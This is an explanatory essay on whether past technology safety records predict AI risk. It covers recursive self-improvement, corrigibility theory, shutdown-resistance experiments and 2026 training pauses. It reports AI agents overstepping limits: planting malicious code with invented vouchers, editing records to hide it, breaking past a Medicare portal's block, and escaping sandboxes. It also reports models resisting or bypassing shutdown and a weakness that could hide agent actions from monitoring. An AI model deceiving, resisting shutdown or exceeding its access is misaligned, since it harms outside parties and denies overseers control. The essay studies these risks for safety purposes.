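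| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The case is the clearest example of how selected actions differ from side effects, because the agent changed its approach when it met an obstacle. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes literally.

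The table's figure of about a fifth is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 goes out of bounds, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. It saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, but said it could not yet estimate how likely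 that was.

Both incidents fit the calculation about tasks that can't be done properly, since many of the agents had, or believed they had, no permitted way to succeed. But AISI says that in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended and went out of bounds anyway.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to find out why the models behaved this way by rerunning them in similar situations and searching the training data for earlier incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Without such work, nobody can say whether the models learned this behaviour because it scored well in training.

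The incidents show that some agents have gone beyond Grace's weak pseudo-agents, which don't look for new ways to reach a goal, but the incidents are not evidence of agents at the most goal-directed end of her range. The agents used unauthorised methods to try to succeed in a test, and people were able to stop them.

### Searches that find something good

A search can just as well turn up something valuable that nobody expected. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They cover 372 groups of results, including solutions to open problems. OpenAI had told Scientific American that a single agent produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

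Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model to replicate the results.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the pace of progress surprised the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI wanted proofs, and only their content and number were unexpected. The method seems to be search in the ordinary sense. Scientific American reported that an earlier result by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. It attributed the success to patience in assembling pieces, not to a profound leap.

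OpenAI's model also failed to solve many problems. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that it attempted about 4,000. If each group of results answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

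Mathematicians have checked only part of the work. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs, while Infobae reported at the end of November that 42 per cent of the main results did. OpenAI had promised to add more, which may explain the difference. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

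A proof that passes in Lean can still leave doubts. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

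On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. It released two, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain logical problems are for computers. Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the experts examining the disproof stressed that their participation does not certify it. OpenAI withheld the third result, a 1,147-page proof about the theory underlying particle physics, while a committee of physicists examined it.

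It is also uncertain how much good the results will do. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. For now, the results are better evidence that a search can find valuable things nobody expected than that it has produced a large benefit.

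### Balance or spread

The mathematical work and the break-ins both came from systems that kept trying until something seemed to work. In mathematics, what passes the check is usually close to what people want, and a failed attempt hurts nobody. In the July tests, the agents could pass the check without doing the task, and they could affect people outside the tests.

Suppose that, of the 1,000 unforeseen actions in the imaginary task, ten are harmful, ten are unusually beneficial and 980 are neutral, and that 20 of the neutral ones work.

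| How the action comes about | Harmful | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as with a side effect | 1% | 1% |
| Search, where all ten harmful and all ten beneficial actions work | 25% | 25% |
| Search, where two harmful and all ten beneficial actions work | 6% | 31% |
| Search, where all ten harmful and two beneficial actions work | 31% | 6% |

Both kinds of surprise become more common in every search in the table. Goal-directedness therefore widens the spread of outcomes whenever actions with large effects are more likely to work than neutral ones. Whether it also shifts the balance between the two kinds depends on which works more often, and that varies by task. The evidence from 2026 includes striking cases of both, but nobody has counted them across a fair sample of tasks, so it doesn't support a general claim that the balance has moved towards harm.

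A wider spread is still a reason to worry about catastrophe. In the second row the balance is as even as in the first, but harmful surprises are 25 times as common. The long safe record of tools is little evidence about harm from selected actions and deserves a low discount weight there, because it consists almost entirely of side effects. The July incidents are direct evidence that such harm can happen, though people contained both and neither came close to a catastrophe.

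Better tests could show how much of the danger comes from badly set tasks. If agents stayed within bounds once every task had a permitted solution and explicit rules, developers could remove much of the danger by setting tasks more carefully. If agents still went out of bounds under those conditions, as some did in the British runs even when they had a workable solution, the third premise would have much stronger support.

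## Self-improvement

Better tests of today's agents would mostly improve our knowledge of those agents, not of later ones. A base rate is a good guide only if the thing we observe stays much the same while we gather evidence. Aspirin tablets still contain the same compound as in 1900, but AI companies replace their models several times a year and increasingly use the current model to help build the next one.

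AI self-improvement is usually called **recursive self-improvement**, but people use the term in different ways. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), some apply it to any use of AI to improve AI, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The first is already happening, and most of the dispute is about the other two.

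### Why a safe record expires

An AI system may have caused no disaster because it behaved well or only because it lacked the ability to cause one. If it lacked the ability, its record stops being evidence of safety as soon as a new version gains that ability. Evidence of good behaviour may last longer, though training can change how a system behaves as well as what it can do.

Discounting older evidence gives a rough idea of how little an old record may count. Suppose each version of a company's model completes a million tasks without serious harm, and each task counts as half a task when judging the next version, a quarter when judging the one after that, and so on. By the time the tenth version appears, its predecessors have completed nine million tasks, but these count as slightly less than one million. The total would stay below one million even after a hundred versions. If the company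 replaced its models twice as often, each version would complete half as many tasks and the limit would fall to half a million.

Evidence would go out of date in this way even if human engineers did all the work, but self-improvement could speed this up by shortening the time between versions. With self-improvement, a fault in one version could also affect the design of the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more if they could fully build their own successors.

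### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about self-improvement in 1965:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.

Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* quotes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

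The explosion doesn't follow from the two premises. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good. Even very capable AI might not cause an explosion if new ideas became harder to find or if research ran short of something else it needed.

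### Earlier loops

Technologies have helped improve themselves before. Nineteenth-century machinists used lathes to make parts for better lathes, and an accurate screw in one machine helped them cut accurate screws for others. But people still had to work out what to improve, find the iron, build the machines and sell them to someone who needed the extra precision.

A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that computers help design the next generation of computers and do more of the work each time. The commenter expected this loop to approach full speed only when people were no longer part of it. Until then, engineers have to decide what to build, and each new generation of chips needs a factory.

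Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Chip research was nevertheless very productive. Tom Davidson has estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for recent graphics chips, though both figures may be too high. This didn't cause an explosion because cheaper chips didn't add chip researchers, so people had to do the additional research. AI that could do research would remove that limit, which is the most important difference between AI and the earlier loops.

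### The condition for acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth worked out what would happen without that limit. They imagined AI that does all the research into AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research ever done in the field) doubles.

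The derivation takes four steps:

1. By the definition of r, efficiency doubles when cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If r is 1, for example, cumulative effort might go from 100 to 200 units and then from 200 to 400, which takes 100 new units and then 200.
3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast.
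4. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time each doubling takes compared with the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took two months. Together they would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
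|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 8.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 13 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 months |

Eth and Davidson guessed that soon after AI took over the research, efficiency would double every month or two, compared with every six months when they wrote. A loop that slows down can therefore still start fast. Even with an r of 0.7, the first three doublings would take about eight months.

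Their best data were for image recognition, where the median estimate of r was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for other kinds of software progress and the fixed supply of chips, they estimated that r was roughly between 0.5 and 2. That range is consistent with either acceleration or a gradual slowdown.

The formula also can't hold forever. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of two months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 18 months. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of its hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can race towards infinity only if the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without racing towards infinity.

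### What compute limits would change

Step 3 assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If a shortage of chips meant that doubling software efficiency made research only 41 per cent faster, the time ratio would be 2^(1/r − 0.5). With an r of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

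Good ideas could also become scarcer if the supply of chips stopped growing. Many past improvements worked best in very large models, so researchers may have been finding easy gains each time more computing power became available.

Eth and Davidson list several ways around these limits. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training a new model can take months, but a thirtyfold gain in efficiency could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold increase in the effective computing power used to train the model.

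Nobody knows how far such methods would go. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips have been inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In practice, the number of chips is also growing, partly because better AI brings in money to buy more.

### The evidence from 2026

In September more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to סרוגים's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, they also included Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the researchers argued that fully automating AI R&D could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand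 who now develop the most advanced models, and that years of progress might then take months or less. They also said that hardware limits, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating everything could prevent this.

Their evidence included Anthropic's estimate that its systems led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, with people supervising only the general direction. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

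The share of research work that AI does is also different from the resulting gain in speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the existing work instantly, the rest would still take 74 per cent of the time, so research would be at most 35 per cent faster. If AI did 50 per cent, research would be at most twice as fast, and at 90 per cent, at most ten times as fast. Most of the speed-up would come once AI did most of the work, so a modest effect today is weak evidence that the effect will stay modest. This calculation leaves out any research AI could add that people would never have done.

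Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the safety report published with a model, found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR later studied the company's internal data and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration in it, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* The two findings are compatible if AI caused most of a speed-up smaller than twofold. But METR relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's own capability index, so outsiders can't easily check its estimate.

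Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers surveyed at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since the first coding agents. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The engineers would have needed about a ninefold gain to reach the threshold.

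Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the effect of each point is increasing, so a two-year average may understate the loop's current strength.

Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Different assumptions about productivity could explain much of the gap between this estimate and the 9 per cent figure. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using 1.4 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives about 2 per cent per point and a loop roughly seven times too weak, which is within Naam's range. Naam also sees no sign yet that AI progress is speeding up, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

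Direct tests of AI research show less dramatic results than the companies' figures. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 of computing power. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far, whereas people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots in an apple harvest that so far pick only the low-hanging fruit.

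Fast progress on easy problems can soon stall. If two parts of training each use half the computing power, training becomes only twice as efficient even if AI eliminates all the computing one part needs. However, METR reports that Cunningham and one of his teammates found none of the evidence for such bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Sixty years without an explosion

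In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that there has not been a single case of sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's prediction. He reports that experiments designed to produce it gave modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people, not models, came up with every major new design.

However, Good expected an explosion only after machines became better than people at designing machines. For most of those sixty years no machine could do AI research unaided, so the lack of an explosion then does not show he was wrong. Only the period since AI began to do a noticeable share of the research is much of a test of his prediction, and it has lasted about two years.

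El Louadi's claims about that period are better supported, although his evidence ends in November 2025, so it doesn't cover the rise in automated research during 2026. Nobody has yet shown AI progress that sustains its own acceleration, and the 9 per cent estimate is below the threshold. His evidence of diminishing returns is weaker. He compares rising spending with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but those gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100 per cent.

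He also points out that AI progress has followed a smooth curve. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a loop can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. With an r of 1.2, a doubling time of six months would be followed by doublings of 5.3 and then 4.8 months. This shortening would be hard to notice because the estimates Eth and Davidson used for language models ranged from about four to eight months. Progress can also be fast without amplifying itself, so it could be mistaken for a self-amplifying loop.

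A smooth progress curve cannot refute the warning of an explosion if the start of one might be invisible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* therefore proposes measuring the self-improvement loop directly, including how well improvements carry over to the next system and how quickly further progress gets harder. Hinton, Bengio and the other researchers want governments to require companies to report the share of research they have automated and their rate of progress.

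These measurements also matter to people who compare AI with electricity. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still expects limits outside the laboratory to prevent any single milestone from suddenly putting everyone out of work. But anyone who uses the record of past tools to judge AI has to assume that the self-improvement loop will stay weak, and AI companies have most of the data needed to check this.

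## Resistance to correction

However fast AI improves, people may still be able to change or withdraw a system that turns out to be harmful. They did this with many earlier technologies, which is a large part of why the record is reassuring. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which nobody regulated chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. CFCs count as a survivable surprise largely because governments stopped their production.

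### Three withdrawals

| Technology | First warning | Withdrawal | Years taken | Who delayed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1959 | 1961 in West Germany, 1962 in Japan | 2 to 3 | Its manufacturers |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1996 in industrial countries, 2010 elsewhere | 22 to 36 | Producers and the governments that protected them |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1996 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | 74 to 99 | Makers of the lead additive, including car and oil companies |

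Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it in 1957, and two years later doctors started reporting nerve damage in patients. The company played down the reports. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug of causing severe birth defects. The company withdrew it within two weeks, after a newspaper printed his suspicion, but a Japanese manufacturer kept selling it until the following September. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety.

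The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, but DuPont and other producers argued that the evidence was too weak to justify going further, and the British and French governments resisted wider controls. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and in 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

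In 1922, before leaded petrol first went on sale, scientists told the US Public Health Service that lead from exhausts might be dangerous. Several workers who made the lead additive died in 1924. The makers suspended sales, but resumed them in 1926 after a government committee found no grounds for a ban. For the next four decades, Robert Kehoe, a doctor paid by the industry, produced much of the research on the additive's safety. When the US government ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued and eventually lost. Another maker, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq so that their countries would keep buying the additive.

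All three cases were chosen because they ended in withdrawal, so they can't show how often correction succeeds. The selection leaves out products such as cigarettes, which are still on sale. The three cases do show that noticing a harm and correcting it are separate problems. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide soon after Lenz linked it to birth defects, though too late for the babies already harmed. In contrast, people suspected that lead in petrol was harmful for half a century before any government forced refiners to reduce it.

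### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why correction so often comes late, a problem called **Collingridge's dilemma**. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which of its effects will need correcting. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

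In 1922, a ban on leaded petrol would have stopped a product that was not yet on sale. Fifty years later, refineries depended on the additive and drivers owned engines designed for leaded fuel. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would remain easy to change even after they were in wide use, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

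In all three cases, the resistance came from owners and users who had already spent money on the technology, not from the technology itself. Governments could overcome this resistance with better evidence, court rulings, substitutes and enough time for companies to switch.

An AI agent that treated its own withdrawal from use as an obstacle would pose a new problem, because its owner might want to stop it and be unable to. Collingridge could also assume that a new technology is easy to change because little depends on it yet, but a system that resisted change could be hard to correct even while it was still in the laboratory. It might even hide the evidence that it needed correcting.

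### Corrigibility and the off switch

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues gave the name **corrigibility** to the property that would prevent this. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they required four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
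- It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to a bad employee who is crafty enough to prevent every attempt to fire them.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have its own reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

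Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which. The robot's three choices then have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person will stop the action if it is bad and otherwise allow it. The off switch benefits the robot by letting the person act on information the robot lacks.

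The table shows that the benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The last column gives the person's error rate above which the robot would do better not to defer, assuming the person makes the wrong decision equally often about good and bad actions.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain over the best alternative | Highest tolerable error rate |
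|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about what a person wants gains nothing by asking them. If the person might make a mistake, or if asking takes any time, the robot does better to decide without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics.

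Certainty would do no harm if it were always justified, because the robot would then do what people wanted anyway. But programmers make mistakes, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave scenarios in which an error in the system's model of what people value removes the incentive to obey. In the example, the programmers might forget to include the −20 outcome. The robot would then be certain that the action was worth +10, and when the person reached for the switch, it would conclude that the person was wrong. The incentive can therefore fail when people most need an off switch. Carey wanted systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as one small module working correctly, but he found difficulties with the simple ways of building them.

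### Thornley's shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defined the **shutdown problem** as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He did not assume that the agent wants what people want. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

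The first theorem covers an agent that can influence whether someone presses the button. The agent will try to prevent or cause the press, depending on which it expects to leave it better off. For example, a delivery robot that values delivered parcels and could deliver ten more by staying on would try to stop people from pressing the button. Most useful goals seem to create a preference of this kind.

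One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Some people who want to keep their jobs would still refuse to lock the manager out of the building, and an agent could have a similar scruple. Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once asked to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. This is a good reply to the idea that an agent with unfinished work must disobey, but it is less helpful against an agent that tries to avoid being asked, as dogs do when they learn to eat such things out of sight.

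Thorstad thinks that arguments about extinction depend on a much stronger claim than that agents sometimes resist shutdown. Agents would have to resist even when their own actions would cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. An agent that places any value on human welfare would have a strong reason to stop. That seems right if the agent knows what its actions will cause, but we can't assume it will, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident misunderstood even the scorer of their own test. Thorstad also warns that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform worse, and that developers should know how common resistance is before adopting them.

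### Experiments with real models

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models bypassed the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent for its o3, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

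Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro had been told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
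| That a shutdown message might come and it should comply | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The clearest instructions also eliminated resistance in two OpenAI models, and all three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. A strong drive to survive would not disappear then. In its written reasoning, Gemini often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle.

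The experiment doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival, and *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* doesn't claim that clear instructions will work everywhere. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well, even in DeepMind's version of the test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw the behaviour as evidence that unclear instructions could cause accidents, not that models were pursuing their own agenda.

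In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, since a system can't finish its task once it is switched off. The reader added that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. A DeepMind researcher answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model resists shutdown only to finish a task a user gave it, the user can also tell it that shutdown comes first, but that might not work on a goal the model acquired in training. Both points are reasonable, and these experiments can't settle the dispute because every model in them had been given its task.

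In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more ordinary circumstances. They inserted a request to stop into records of software work and asked each of seven models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their trusted operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent on recorded conversations with real developers.

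Failure rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests on the second set, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of tests on any set. In 61 per cent of the failures in the developer conversations, or slightly less than 1 per cent of those tests, the model checked the signature, found it genuine and carried on anyway. When models gave a reason, they often said that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One model, warned that it was running out of budget and told to stop, decided to apply its fix quickly instead.

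Agents are sometimes right to be suspicious of a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and Fable 5's failures to comply on the second set rose from none to 23 per cent. They then planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. An agent that obeys every request to stop is easy to sabotage, so agents need a reliable way of knowing who is asking as well as greater obedience.

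The tests also left out the behaviour that Thornley's theorem is mainly about, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever asking it to stop would get a perfect score. They recorded only whether a model agreed to stop and did not check that anything had shut down. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes agreeing to stop from shutting down in its formal definition of the problem, under which a system is shut down only when any subagents it controls have shut down too.

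### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence that people can still correct AI is what companies did after the incidents of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued. OpenAI said the changes had come at "great cost". Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

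OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause in training covered its most capable models and lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

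Also in September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reported that the model had not met the company's safety standards. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some ways but still fell short on staying within its authorised limits and on telling users what it had done.

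In Collingridge's terms, this correction came when change was easiest, before any customer relied on the model. OpenAI acted within weeks in all three cases, whereas Ethyl defended leaded petrol for decades. But these systems were also easy to stop, because they ran on the company's own computers and it could halt them without their cooperation. No report describes a model trying to prevent a pause. The pauses are therefore better evidence of a company's willingness to stop than of what would happen if a system resisted.

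External control also depends on containing the system and monitoring what it does. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

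### The Medicare portal

People were much slower to notice a break-in at an Australian government website. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research public spending on medicine. When a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Dates are given in Australian time.

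| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
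| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It started the review after the much more conspicuous Hugging Face incident in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so without that incident the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden for longer. The Australian government had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that an investigation would examine why.

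Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told the agency, by emailing its inbox for public tip-offs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The agency's staff took the portal offline about four days after reading the email.

The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. The agent ignored a refusal, but it did not contribute to the delay that followed. Much as in the older cases, the delay came from a company that had not been looking for a problem and was then slow to report it. Noticing and reporting took up nearly all of the 88 days.

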